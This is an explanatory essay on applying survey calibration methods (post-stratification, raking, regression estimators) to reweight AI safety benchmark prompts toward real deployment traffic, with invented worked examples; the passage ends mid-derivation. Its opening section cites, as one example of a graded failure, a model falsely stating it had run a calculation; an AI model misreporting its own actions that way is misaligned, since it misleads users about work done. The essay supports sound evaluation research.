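# Calibrating safety benchmarks to deployment traffic when only some prompt features are matched

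## What a safety score estimates and why prompts are reweighted

A safety benchmark is a collection of prompts for testing how often an AI language model misbehaves. A prompt is the text the model receives, which may be a question, an instruction, or a whole conversation up to the model's next reply. The tester runs the model on every prompt, and a grader (a person, a fixed rule or another AI model) decides whether each response counts as a failure. Working instructions for a bomb would usually count, and so might a false statement that the model had run a calculation. The failure rate is the share of responses graded as failures. Developers publish this rate, or its complement, as a safety score.

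Real users send a different mix of prompts from the one in the benchmark. Survey statisticians face the same problem when the people who answer a questionnaire differ from the population, and one of their standard remedies is the calibration estimator. This is a weighted average whose weights change as little as possible while making chosen weighted sample totals equal known population totals. Applied to a benchmark, it gives some prompts more weight and others less so that the set matches real usage in, say, topic and language. The corrected score may still be wrong on average, because topic and language are only some of the things that affect how a model behaves.

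A safety score is meant to estimate the deployment rate, which is the failure rate over traffic, the prompts and conversations that real users send to a deployed model over a stated period. Both what counts as a failure and which traffic is included need to be defined. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API use and any conversation with a file attached, so its rates best describe the remaining conversations. A language model did the grading, based only on the last response in each conversation.

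The ratio between two models' failure rates can also depend on which behaviours count as failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Google's Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of responses and wrote essentially no gibberish, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused more often but wrote gibberish 6.10% of the time.

### Shares times rates

Sort a set of prompts into kinds, so that each prompt belongs to exactly one. Write $p_k$ for the share of prompts that are of kind $k$, and $f_k$ for the model's failure rate on that kind. The overall failure rate is

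$$F = \sum_k p_k f_k .$$

This is plain arithmetic, and it holds for any set of prompts and any way of sorting them. It also means that one model can get very different scores on two sets of prompts without behaving any differently. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Kind of prompt | Failure rate | Share of benchmark A | Share of benchmark B | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
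| Sensitive questions | 2% | 40% | 40% | 4.5% |
| Jailbreak attempts | 30% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **15.81%** | **3.85%** | **0.335%** |

Benchmark A's score is 47 times the deployment rate. Almost all of that score comes from jailbreak attempts, which are prompts worded to get around the model's safety training. These attempts make up one in two hundred prompts in deployment traffic.

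The ranking of two models can also reverse. Suppose a second model fails on only 10% of jailbreak attempts but on 0.5% of ordinary requests, and matches the first on sensitive questions. It scores 5.85% on benchmark A, which makes it look nearly three times as safe as the first. On deployment traffic, it fails 0.615% of the time, almost twice as often as the first.

The gap matters when a score is used to forecast incidents. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* averages the failure rate over 90 equally weighted prompts and multiplies it by an expected volume of queries to get an expected number of incidents. With 9,000 responses per model, or a hundred per prompt, the average is a good measure of behaviour on those 90 prompts, but the forecast also assumes that users' queries fail at the same average rate. For benchmark A in the table, a million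 queries would give a forecast of 158,100 failures, while the true figure would be 3,350.

Reweighting keeps the benchmark's failure rate for each type of prompt but replaces that type's share of the benchmark with its share of traffic. Each ordinary request in benchmark A then counts 9.5 times (95% divided by 10%), each jailbreak attempt counts one hundredth of a time, and the score comes out at 0.335%. Survey researchers call this simple form of reweighting post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applied it after using models to rewrite benchmark prompts in various writing styles. Some rewrites failed, which left the mix of prompts unbalanced. To correct this, the paper sorted the original prompts into ten groups by difficulty and weighted each group by its share of the original benchmark. That mix was an easier target than traffic because it was known exactly.

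### Where benchmark prompts come from

Reweighting would be unnecessary if benchmark prompts were a random sample of deployment traffic. A plain average treats them as a random sample of some population of prompts, as Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They tested four well-known benchmarks with 100,000 random sets of prompt weights. A model's score could move by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and by up to 3% on the fourth, a news summarisation test. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places under about half of the weightings. Other schemes, which weighted prompts according to clusters of similar model performance, moved some models by as many as five ranks.

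That study is good evidence that equal weighting is a substantive choice, but weak evidence of how large the problem is for safety scores, since all four benchmarks measured capabilities and none of the weights came from real usage. Random weights probably understate the problem. They are unrelated to prompt difficulty, so their effects largely cancel over a thousand prompts, whereas weights taken from traffic would consistently reduce the influence of adversarial prompts.

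Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, most of them not about safety. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them. At least some targeted sampling, in which authors map out a space of tasks and pick from it strategically, was used in 55.2%. Authors wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks and generated items with language models in 31.2%. Even the random samples came from a task space that the authors had defined, which may not resemble what users send.

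The distortion in safety tests is mostly deliberate. A random thousand prompts from the traffic in the table would contain about five jailbreak attempts and yield three or four failures, too few to learn much from, so testers seek out prompts that are likely to cause failures. Williams and colleagues describe the usual result as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". The main safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use real conversations, but OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and the card warns: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." For the card's fixed set of jailbreaks, attacker models wrote prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score poorly.

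This kind of selection can change both the mix of topics and the kinds of conversations within a topic. For example, a conversation about self-harm may be in the test set because an earlier model mishandled it, which makes it unlike the average conversation about self-harm.

A benchmark of this sort can still do what its makers wanted, such as showing whether a new model improves on an old one in hard cases, but problems arise when someone reads its score as a forecast of behavior in deployment. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many benchmarks were never meant as evidence for real-world decisions.

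*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of current safety benchmarks, reviewing 210 of them. It found that 81% test only for known risks chosen in advance, and 79% rely mainly or solely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Fixed data sets are used in 89%, though users' habits change. In 68%, the model answers a single message, though real conversations often continue over several. Only 34% state which risks they don't cover. Yu and colleagues stopped adding benchmarks once new ones stopped showing new patterns, and they ask readers to treat the counts as "indicative trends". A difference of a few percentage points therefore means little, but the general direction is hard to doubt.

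### Bias and sampling noise

A score can differ from the deployment rate because of sampling noise, or because the prompts come from the wrong mix, which causes bias. Sampling noise is the reason another thousand prompts, chosen in the same way, would give a slightly different score. Bias is the difference between the deployment rate and the average score over many such samples.

Testing more prompts reduces only the sampling noise in the score. If the failure rate is $F$ and the testers draw $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$. With 1,000 prompts drawn from benchmark A's mix, the 95% confidence interval is about 15.8% plus or minus 2.3 percentage points. With 100,000 prompts, it narrows to plus or minus 0.23 points but is still centred on 15.8%, while the deployment rate is 0.335%.

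Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same separation, using the terms statistical sufficiency and distributional validity, and calculates how many prompts the first requires. If the true failure rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, is well above that number. But the 1% in this calculation is the failure rate on prompts like those in AdvBench. It could be far from the rate over traffic, and the 520 prompts contain no information about that difference.

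NIST, the US standards agency, draws a related distinction in its publication AI 800-3, which its *New Report* introduced in February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because it has to allow for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither figure is a deployment rate, because even the wider universe consists of questions like those in the benchmark.

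Published error bars usually cover only noise, and many benchmarks report none. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

### Other meanings of "calibration"

The word has at least two other uses in this literature, and they are easy to confuse with the survey one.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Yu and colleagues use the term in this sense when they object that benchmark authors treat observed failure frequencies as "calibrated probabilities" of unsafe behaviour. Reweighting a benchmark's prompts does not by itself make its score calibrated, since the adjusted score may still be wrong.

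Calibration can also mean fitting a curve that converts one measurement into another. Williams and colleagues did this with OpenAI's collections of difficult prompts. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of earlier GPT-5 series models' test scores and the failure rates later seen in production, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's production failure rates from its test scores. Fitting such a curve requires failure rates from past deployments. Testers who don't have them can still calibrate weights using only facts about the prompts in traffic, which is much of the appeal of that method.

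Yu and colleagues also propose a "calibrated frequency", which is the failure rate in a category of harm multiplied by that category's share of real conversations. Despite its name, it belongs with reweighting because it is a single term of the share-times-rate sum.

### The argument for an unbiased score

A calibration variable is a prompt feature whose weighted total in the benchmark the estimator forces to equal its total in traffic. Call prompts that agree on every calibration variable a matched group. In the simplest case the tester knows what share of traffic each group makes up and weights the benchmark to reproduce all of those shares. The case for trusting the result then rests on four premises:

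1. Within each matched group, the benchmark and the traffic have the same failure rate.
2. The benchmark covers every kind of traffic.
3. The traffic totals are right.
4. The model, its environment and the grader are the same in both settings.

If all four premises hold, the expected calibrated score equals the deployment rate. The deployment rate is the sum, over matched groups, of each group's share of traffic times its failure rate in traffic. Premise 3 gives the correct shares. Premise 2 ensures that every group has some benchmark prompts from which to estimate a failure rate. Premises 1 and 4 let the tester substitute each group's benchmark failure rate for its failure rate in traffic.

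Premise 1 is about which prompts are in a group, and premise 4 is about whether the same prompt would lead to the same verdict in the test and in production. The verdicts might differ if, for instance, the model has a working web browser in one setting and a broken imitation in the other. Williams and colleagues measured these two sources of error separately by rerunning GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and from an earlier model's.

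The premises are sufficient for an unbiased score but not necessary, because two errors can cancel. A tester who has only the benchmark and the traffic totals cannot tell whether errors have cancelled. The tester can check whether the benchmark is missing a group, and can ask how good the traffic totals are. Premise 1 is harder to check because it depends on everything about the prompts that the calibration left out, including properties that nobody recorded.

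## How a calibration estimator sets the weights

Deville and Särndal set out the general method of calibration in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling* (1990), and their 1992 journal article made it a standard tool of national statistical offices. The method requires starting weights, calibration variables with known totals, and a measure of the distance between the new weights and the starting ones.

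An invented benchmark has 800 prompts on sensitive topics and 200 ordinary prompts. Averaged over many runs, the model fails on 15.5% of the sensitive prompts and 2.05% of the ordinary ones, so its raw score is 12.81%. In traffic, 5% of prompts are sensitive and 95% are ordinary.

### Starting weights and known totals

A probability survey randomly selects each member $k$ of the population with a known probability $\pi_k$. The starting weight is $d_k = 1/\pi_k$, so a person with a one-in-a-hundred chance of selection stands for 100 people. Haziza and Beaumont (2017) show in *Construction of Weights in Surveys* that these weights alone give an unbiased estimate of the population total for any question in the survey. The person contributes 100 times her answer when she is selected, which happens 1% of the time, and nothing otherwise, so on average her answer counts once.

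Nobody draws benchmark prompts with known selection chances, so the natural choice is to set $d_k = 1$ for every prompt, which means starting from the plain average.

Write $\mathbf{x}_k$ for the list of values that the calibration variables take for prompt $k$. With topic as the only feature, a sensitive prompt has $\mathbf{x}_k = (1, 0)$ and an ordinary one has $\mathbf{x}_k = (0, 1)$. Write $\mathbf{t}_x$ for the list of traffic totals, scaled here to the size of the benchmark: 50 sensitive prompts and 950 ordinary ones. The starting weights give 800 and 200 instead. The new weights $w_k$ have to satisfy the calibration equation

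$$\sum_k w_k \mathbf{x}_k = \mathbf{t}_x .$$

In *Comments on "Jean-Claude Deville's contributions to survey theory and official statistics"*, Särndal (2023) recalls that the word "calibration" brought to mind old shop scales, whose certified metal weights guaranteed the customer a correct measure.

The right-hand side contains only totals, so a developer could announce that 5% of its traffic is sensitive without releasing any conversations, and an outside tester could calibrate to that number.

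### The distance and the formula

Many sets of weights satisfy the calibration equation. For instance, one ordinary prompt could get a weight of 950 and the other 199 a weight of zero. To choose among them, Deville and Särndal take the set that is closest to the starting weights. Their basic measure of distance is

$$\sum_k \frac{(w_k - d_k)^2}{d_k} .$$

Dividing by $d_k$ makes the same absolute change cost less when the starting weight is large. Raising a weight from 100 to 110 adds 1 to the distance, while raising one from 10 to 20 adds 10. (The full version has an extra constant for each unit, which statisticians usually set to one.)

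This is a standard constrained minimisation. Attach a multiplier to each calibration equation, collect the multipliers in a list $\boldsymbol\lambda$, and set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero. Up to a constant that $\boldsymbol\lambda$ can absorb, this gives $(w_k - d_k)/d_k = \mathbf{x}_k^\top \boldsymbol\lambda$. Putting the resulting weights back into the calibration equation determines $\boldsymbol\lambda$:

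$$w_k = d_k\left(1 + \mathbf{x}_k^\top \boldsymbol\lambda\right), \qquad \boldsymbol\lambda = \Big(\sum_j d_j \mathbf{x}_j \mathbf{x}_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\Big(\mathbf{t}_x - \sum_j d_j \mathbf{x}_j\Big).$$

The last bracket is the gap between the traffic totals and the totals under the starting weights. The matrix contains the amount of each feature in the sample and the overlap between features. Multiplying the gap by the inverse of this matrix gives one adjustment per calibration variable. A prompt's weight then changes by the sum of the adjustments for the features it has.

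In the example, the gap is $50 - 800 = -750$ for sensitive prompts and $950 - 200 = 750$ for ordinary ones. The matrix has 800 and 200 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because no prompt is both sensitive and ordinary. The adjustments are therefore $-750/800 = -0.9375$ and $750/200 = 3.75$, and the weights are 0.0625 and 4.75. The calibrated score is

$$\frac{800 \times 0.0625 \times 15.5\% + 200 \times 4.75 \times 2.05\%}{1000} = 2.72\% .$$

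The formula for the weights does not use the model's failures. A tester can therefore compute the weights once and apply them to any model and any type of misbehaviour, just as a statistical office uses one set of weights for every question in a survey. For the same reason, the calculation does not check whether topic is strongly related to failure.

The weights should add up to the size of the sample, but the calibration equation guarantees this only if the variables account for every prompt. If the tester calibrated on "sensitive" alone, with $x_k = 1$ for sensitive prompts and 0 for the rest, the ordinary prompts would keep their weight of 1, the weights would add up to 250, and sensitive prompts would make up a fifth of the weighted set. Singh and Arnab (2009), in *On Calibration of Design Weights*, argue that survey software should always fix the sum of the weights. They drew all 15,504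 possible samples of five from a population of 20 city blocks. Fixing the sum cut the mean squared error by about three quarters in one version of the data and by about 18% in another.

### Post-stratification, regression and raking

Three older survey methods are special cases of this scheme. The topic example uses one of them, post-stratification, which also corrected benchmark A earlier. Its groups don't overlap, so the constraint fixes a single adjustment for each group, whichever distance is chosen.

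The squared distance in general reproduces the regression estimator. Let $y_k$ be 1 if the model fails on prompt $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\sum_k w_k y_k = \sum_k d_k y_k + \Big(\mathbf{t}_x - \sum_k d_k \mathbf{x}_k\Big)^{\!\top} \hat{\mathbf{B}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{B}}$ contains the coefficients from a weighted linear regression of failure on the calibration variables. The estimator takes the raw number of failures and corrects it by the number that the regression predicts from the gap in features. In the example, the coefficients are just the two failure rates, so the correction is $128.1 - 750 \times 0.155 + 750 \times 0.0205 = 27.2$ failures per thousand prompts. Särndal says that he knew this estimator first. He noticed that its implied weights reproduce the known totals exactly, and he and Deville then looked for a more general theory behind that property.

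The regression form also shows that matching the average of a numeric variable treats its effect on the failure rate as linear. For example, a tester who matches the average number of earlier turns in a conversation corrects the score as though each extra turn changed the failure rate by the same amount.

Raking is for cases where the tester knows the total for each feature but not for combinations of features. Deville and Särndal cite France's annual employment survey of about 130,000 people, which gave excellent estimates of the number of people in each age group and each occupational category, but only modestly precise ones for combinations of the two. Traffic data may well have the same limitation, with good estimates for each topic and each language but poor ones for a combination such as sensitive prompts in Portuguese.

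Suppose that 700 of the 800 sensitive prompts and 150 of the 200 ordinary prompts in the example are in English, and that English makes up 60% of traffic. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, first scales the weights to match the topic totals. The weighted number of English prompts is then 756, when it should be 600, so the next step multiplies the weights of English prompts by 0.79 and all other weights by 1.64. This changes the topic totals slightly, so the tester rescales by topic again, then by language, and continues until the weights stop changing.

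W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published this procedure in 1940 for adjusting census tables. It minimises $\sum_k \{w_k \log(w_k/d_k) - w_k + d_k\}$, known as the Kullback–Leibler or entropy distance. The resulting weights have the form $w_k = d_k \exp(\mathbf{x}_k^\top\boldsymbol\lambda)$, so each feature multiplies the weight by a factor instead of adding to it. According to Deville and Särndal, Deming and Stephan apparently thought that the procedure minimised the squared distance, for which they had worked out the equations. Deming later noted that it doesn't. *Survey calibration for causal inference* (Beręsewicz, 2023) notes that researchers who estimate treatment effects use the same method, under the name of entropy balancing, to make an untreated group resemble a treated one.

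Raking fills in the unknown combinations by preserving the association between the features in the starting sample. In the example, it implies that 1.1% of traffic is both sensitive and not in English. The traffic totals alone are compatible with anything from 0% to 5%, so the 1.1% figure depends on how the benchmark happened to be put together.

### Negative and extreme weights

The squared distance can make weights negative, since nothing in $1 + \mathbf{x}_k^\top \boldsymbol\lambda$ keeps it above zero. This happens in the same example:

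| Kind of prompt | Number in benchmark | Raking weight | Squared-distance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, English | 700 | 0.055 | −0.094 |
| Sensitive, other language | 100 | 0.114 | 1.156 |
| Ordinary, English | 150 | 3.743 | 4.438 |
| Ordinary, other language | 50 | 7.771 | 5.688 |

Both sets of weights match the traffic totals for topic and language exactly. But the squared distance gives sensitive English prompts a negative share of traffic, so a model that failed more often on them would get a lower estimated failure rate. That negative share offsets an 11.6% share for sensitive prompts in other languages, even though all sensitive prompts together make up 5% of traffic.

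Raking avoids negative weights because an exponential is always positive. But it can produce very large weights, and then a handful of prompts may determine the score. Deville and Särndal therefore offer distances that keep each weight between a lower and an upper multiple of its starting value.

Limits on the weights can make the problem impossible to solve, though. If no weight in the topic example may exceed 4, the weights of the 200 ordinary prompts can add up to at most 800, but the constraint requires 950. A tester who imposed the cap anyway and gave the remaining weight to the sensitive prompts would get a score of 4.74% instead of 2.72%. Statistical offices sometimes trim large weights, as Haziza and Beaumont describe, because weights that vary widely but are barely related to the answers make estimates unstable. In this example, however, the large weights are justified because the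 benchmark has few of the prompts that make up most of the traffic.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights waste part of the sample. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2} .$$

The topic weights give an effective sample size of $1000^2 / (800 \times 0.0625^2 + 200 \times 4.75^2) = 1000^2 / 4515.6$, or about 221 out of 1,000. Raking on language as well reduces it to 195.

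Kish's formula is a rule of thumb that uses only the weights and ignores how failures vary between groups. In the topic example, it somewhat understates the effective sample size. If we treat the topic shares as exact, the calibrated score has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, about what 290 randomly drawn traffic prompts would give. The 95% confidence interval still runs from roughly 0.9% to 4.6%. The raw score has a similar standard error, 1.06 points, but is almost five times as large.

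Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the ordinary prompts, which contribute 1.95 of the 2.72 points, an amount estimated from only about four failures. Adding another thousand ordinary prompts to the benchmark would narrow the interval by more than half, while another thousand sensitive prompts would barely narrow it. Testers who plan to calibrate should therefore collect many more ordinary prompts than a benchmark usually has, even though most of them will produce no failures.

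Calibrating on every available feature can make the estimate worse. With ten yes-or-no features, full post-stratification has 1,024 groups, more than the benchmark has prompts, so some groups must be empty and have no failure rate to reweight. Raking on the ten separate totals needs only eleven constraints, including the one on the sum of the weights, but even separate totals can become too many. The weights then become unstable, and the estimate can have a larger error than if it used none of the extra information. When variables overlap heavily, the matrix in the formula is close to having no inverse, and small gaps in the totals produce very large adjustments to the weights. *Calibration and Partial Calibration on Principal Components* (Cardot, Goga and Shehzad, 2014) describes this problem, which survey statisticians call over-calibration.

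Their own application had 336 calibration variables, one for each half-hour of electricity use in the previous week. They compressed these into principal components, a few combinations that capture most of the variation, and used as many as they could while keeping every weight positive. Other statisticians select a subset of the variables, or allow the weighted totals to miss their targets slightly, with a penalty that grows with the size of the miss. If a tester steadies a benchmark's weights in these ways, the benchmark may still differ from traffic on any feature the tester dropped or matched only loosely.

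### What changes with a benchmark

Deville and Särndal developed the theory for a random sample with known selection probabilities. Särndal describes this original setting as "ideal survey conditions", in which everyone responds and there are no other errors. The starting estimate is already unbiased, so calibration only corrects chance mismatches between the sample and the population. If the tester drew 1,000 prompts at random from the traffic in the example, about 50 would be sensitive, with a range of roughly 37 to 63 in 95% of samples. The weight on sensitive prompts would therefore usually be between 0.8 and 1.4. Särndal notes that the adjustment factors are close to one in large samples.

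In that setting, calibration reduces variance. Ardilly, Haziza and colleagues (2023) explain in *Jean-Claude Deville’s contributions to survey theory and official statistics* that the variance depends on the residuals, the part of each answer that the calibration variables do not predict. Topic is a weak predictor of any single failure, since most sensitive prompts get a safe response. Calibrating the random sample on topic would therefore lower the variance of the estimated failure rate by only about 3%. Calibration also introduces a small bias, which becomes negligible relative to the variance as the sample grows.

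Applying the same formula to the benchmark moves the score by ten percentage points. The mismatch exists because someone chose the prompts for their difficulty, and drawing more prompts the same way would reproduce it. Ardilly and colleagues call this systematic distortion, as opposed to the random distortion of an ideal survey, and associate it with surveys in which some people don't respond. A benchmark's starting weights don't reduce this bias, so calibration alone has to remove it.

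Haziza and Beaumont give a formula for the size of that bias. In a large population, the relative error of a plain average is the correlation between selection chance and outcome, multiplied by the relative spread of each (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If the true rate in the example were 2.72%, the correlation would be only 0.18, but the raw score would still be 4.7 times too high because failures are rare and the chances of selection are so uneven.

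The choice of distance also matters when the selection chances are unknown. Ardilly and colleagues explain that choosing a distance then amounts to choosing a model of how those chances depend on the calibration variables, and the wrong model will generally leave the estimate biased. Deville and Särndal proved that all their distances give nearly the same estimate in large random samples, and concluded that the choice could be made for convenience, but their proof requires the starting totals to be close to the known ones.

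To see the size of the effect in the language example, suppose the model fails on 16% of sensitive prompts in English and 12% of those in other languages. On ordinary prompts, it fails on 2% in English and 2.2% in other languages. The averages are still 15.5% for sensitive prompts and 2.05% for ordinary ones. With the same prompts, responses and traffic totals, the raking weights give a score of 2.73% and the squared-distance weights give 2.29%. The two scores would agree if language changed the failure rate by the same number of percentage points in both topics, but a tester has no reason to expect that.

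Calibration can still reduce bias in samples that were not drawn at random. Beręsewicz and Szymkowiak (2023), in *A note on joint calibration estimators for totals and quantiles*, simulated a population of 20,000 and a sample of about half of it, in which the chance of selection rose with four variables. The uncorrected average of the outcome was too high by about 0.94, roughly a tenth of the true value, and calibrating on the totals of all four variables reduced the bias to 0.011 or less. But the outcome was a simple sum of those four variables and noise, and the researchers knew every variable that drove selection because they had designed the simulation.

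Outside a simulation, the list is a matter of judgement. Wu (2023), in *Calibration Techniques for Model-based Prediction and Doubly Robust Estimation*, says that analysing a non-probability sample requires information about the target population and assumptions about the unknown selection process. Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues (2020), writing about opinion polls, say that such assumptions "cannot be fully tested".

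The topic-only score of 2.72% therefore still depends on premise 1 holding for each topic. The weighted benchmark matches traffic perfectly on topic, but that isn't evidence for the premise, because the constraint forces this match whatever the prompts are like.

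## The error that remains when some features are left unmatched

If the model's failure rate on a topic differs between the benchmark and traffic, premise 1 is false and the topic-only score is generally wrong. We can calculate the size of the error with a little algebra.

### The remaining bias in matched groups

Suppose that premises 2 to 4 hold, so that only premise 1 is in doubt. Write $t_g$ for the share of traffic in matched group $g$, $f_g^B$ for the model's failure rate on the benchmark prompts in that group, and $f_g^T$ for its failure rate on the traffic in that group. The expected calibrated score is $\sum_g t_g f_g^B$ and the deployment rate is $\sum_g t_g f_g^T$. Subtracting one from the other gives the remaining bias:

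$$\sum_g t_g \left(f_g^B - f_g^T\right).$$

The number of prompts doesn't appear in this expression, and gaps of opposite sign can cancel.

To see where a gap comes from, take one unmatched feature with two values. A prompt's wording might be adversarial, as in a jailbreak attempt, or it might be plain. Let $a_g^B$ and $a_g^T$ be the adversarial shares of group $g$ in the benchmark and in traffic, and let $f_{g1}$ and $f_{g0}$ be the failure rates on adversarial and plain prompts in that group. If the model treats a prompt of a given topic and wording the same wherever it comes from, then

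$$f_g^B - f_g^T = \left(a_g^B - a_g^T\right)\left(f_{g1} - f_{g0}\right).$$

The gap is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. An unmatched feature therefore causes bias only if, within groups, it changes the failure rate and is distributed differently in the benchmark than in traffic. For example, spelling mistakes could be ten times as common in traffic without causing bias if the model's failures don't depend on them.

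The remaining error depends on how the unmatched features are distributed within each matched group, and overall figures can overstate or understate the mismatch there. If a benchmark has too many long prompts only because it has too many sensitive ones, which tend to be long, then matching topic also corrects length. But a feature with the same overall share in the benchmark and in deployment traffic can still cause bias if the benchmark has too much of it in one topic and too little in another.

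Real prompts have many unmatched features, some of which raise the score while others lower it. Together they cause a gap when the people who chose the benchmark prompts tended, within a topic, to pick prompts the model is more likely to fail on. Safety testers usually choose prompts this way.

### The worked example in full

Suppose that 75% of the invented benchmark's 800 sensitive prompts and 50% of its 200 ordinary prompts have adversarial wording, while in traffic the figures are 10% and 1%. (Language plays no part in this version of the example.)

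| Kind of prompt | Failure rate | Share of benchmark | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, adversarial | 20% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Sensitive, plain | 2% | 20% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 4% | 10% | 0.95% |
| Ordinary, plain | 0.1% | 10% | 94.05% |

These rates reproduce the benchmark averages from before, 15.5% for sensitive prompts and 2.05% for ordinary ones. In traffic, however, the model fails on only 3.8% of sensitive prompts and 0.139% of ordinary ones, so the true deployment rate is 0.322%. Calibrating on topic gave 2.72%. The remaining bias, in percentage points, is

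$$0.05 \times (15.5 - 3.8) + 0.95 \times (2.05 - 0.139) = 0.585 + 1.815 = 2.40 .$$

About three quarters of this bias comes from the ordinary prompts, even though the model rarely fails on them. Calibration gave each ordinary prompt a weight of 4.75, and half of those prompts used adversarial wording. Ordinary requests in adversarial wording therefore make up 47.5% of the weighted benchmark but less than 1% of traffic.

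A tester who knew only the topics would see no sign of this error. The 95% confidence interval for the calibrated score was roughly 0.9% to 4.6%, which excludes the true rate.

How well the topic correction worked depends on how we measure error. The raw score of 12.81% was 12.49 points too high and the calibrated score is 2.40 points too high, so calibration removed 81% of the absolute error. But the raw score was 40 times the deployment rate and the calibrated score is still 8.5 times that rate, so on a logarithmic scale calibration closed only 42% of the gap.

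For rare failures, the ratio is a better measure of the error than the difference. In an incident forecast like the one in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a score 8.5 times too high gives a forecast of about 27,200 failures in a million queries when about 3,200 occur. A developer deciding how many reviewers to hire, or whether a release is acceptable at all, would care about the factor of 8.5 and not the 2.40-point difference.

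Williams and colleagues chose their main error measure for these reasons. They divide the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller, so an estimate of half the true rate counts as just as wrong as an estimate of double. Differences between the rates are uninformative because failures are so rare in their production data. Across the nine categories of disallowed content that they could compare with OpenAI's difficult prompts, GPT-5.4's failure rates ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 responses for self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content. A useless forecast of zero for every category would have been within 0.12 percentage points each time.

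### Separate totals and joint cells

Suppose now that the tester labels every benchmark prompt for wording and learns that 1.45% of traffic is adversarial. The results depend on how she uses this information:

| What the tester matches | Calibrated score | Score divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.81% | 39.8 |
| Topic only | 2.72% | 8.5 |
| Wording only | 1.60% | 5.0 |
| Topic and wording as separate totals, by raking | 0.279% | 0.87 |
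| All four combinations of topic and wording | 0.322% | 1.00 |

Raking on the two separate totals (the margins, in survey terms) comes close, but its estimate is 13% too low. It matches both margins exactly but gets wrong how often the two features occur together. In the benchmark, the odds that a prompt is adversarial are 3 to 1 for sensitive prompts and 1 to 1 for ordinary ones, a ratio of 3. In traffic, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, a ratio of 11. Raking preserves the benchmark's ratio, so it gives sensitive adversarial prompts, on which the model fails most often, a share of 0.19% instead of the true 0.5%.

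Underestimating the share of sensitive adversarial prompts affects the raked score because of an interaction between topic and wording: adversarial wording adds 18 percentage points to the failure rate on sensitive prompts but only 3.9 on ordinary ones. The error equals the shortfall in that share, 0.307 percentage points, multiplied by the difference between the two effects, 14.1 percentage points, or about 0.043 percentage points. If adversarial wording added the same number of points in both topics, the raked score would be exactly right even with the wrong share.

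The squared distance does far worse with the same two totals. It gives each sensitive adversarial prompt a weight of −0.56 and produces an impossible failure rate of −4.5%, which is further from the truth than the score from matching topic alone.

Matching all four combinations removes the bias, because in this example nothing else affects failures, but the tester must also know what share of traffic is both sensitive and adversarial. The estimate is also noisy, because the benchmark's 100 plain ordinary prompts now stand for 94% of traffic and the model fails on one in a thousand such prompts. About nine in ten such benchmarks would contain no failures on these prompts and give a score of around 0.23%, while a single failure would raise the score to about 1.2%. The standard error is 0.30 percentage points, nearly as large as the failure rate itself.

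### The bias of the general estimator

Most calibrations use overlapping or numeric features, which do not sort prompts into separate groups. Särndal and Lundström (2008), in *Assessing Auxiliary Vectors for Control of Nonresponse Bias in the Calibration Estimator*, give an expression for the remaining bias that also covers these cases, as long as the weights come from the squared distance and add up to a fixed total. They studied survey nonresponse, where each person $k$ in the population $U$ has an unknown chance $\theta_k > 0$ of responding. For a benchmark, $U$ is the set of prompts in traffic and $\theta_k$ is the chance that a prompt like $k$ ends up in the benchmark.

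The exact bias is intractable because the weights themselves depend on who responds. Särndal and Lundström therefore work with a close approximation that they call the nearbias:

$$\Big(\sum_U \mathbf{x}_k\Big)^{\!\top}\left(\mathbf{B}_\theta - \mathbf{B}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{B}$ contains the coefficients of a regression of the outcome on the calibration variables over the whole population. $\mathbf{B}_\theta$ contains the coefficients from the same regression when each member counts in proportion to its chance of responding, and those are the ones that the respondents reveal. With topic as the only feature, the coefficients are simply failure rates. $\mathbf{B}_\theta$ is 15.5% and 2.05%, $\mathbf{B}$ is 3.8% and 0.139%, and the expression reduces to the sum over matched groups. (It gives a bias in the total number of failures, so one divides by the size of the population to get a rate.)

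Särndal and Lundström also rewrite the nearbias in a form that shows when it disappears:

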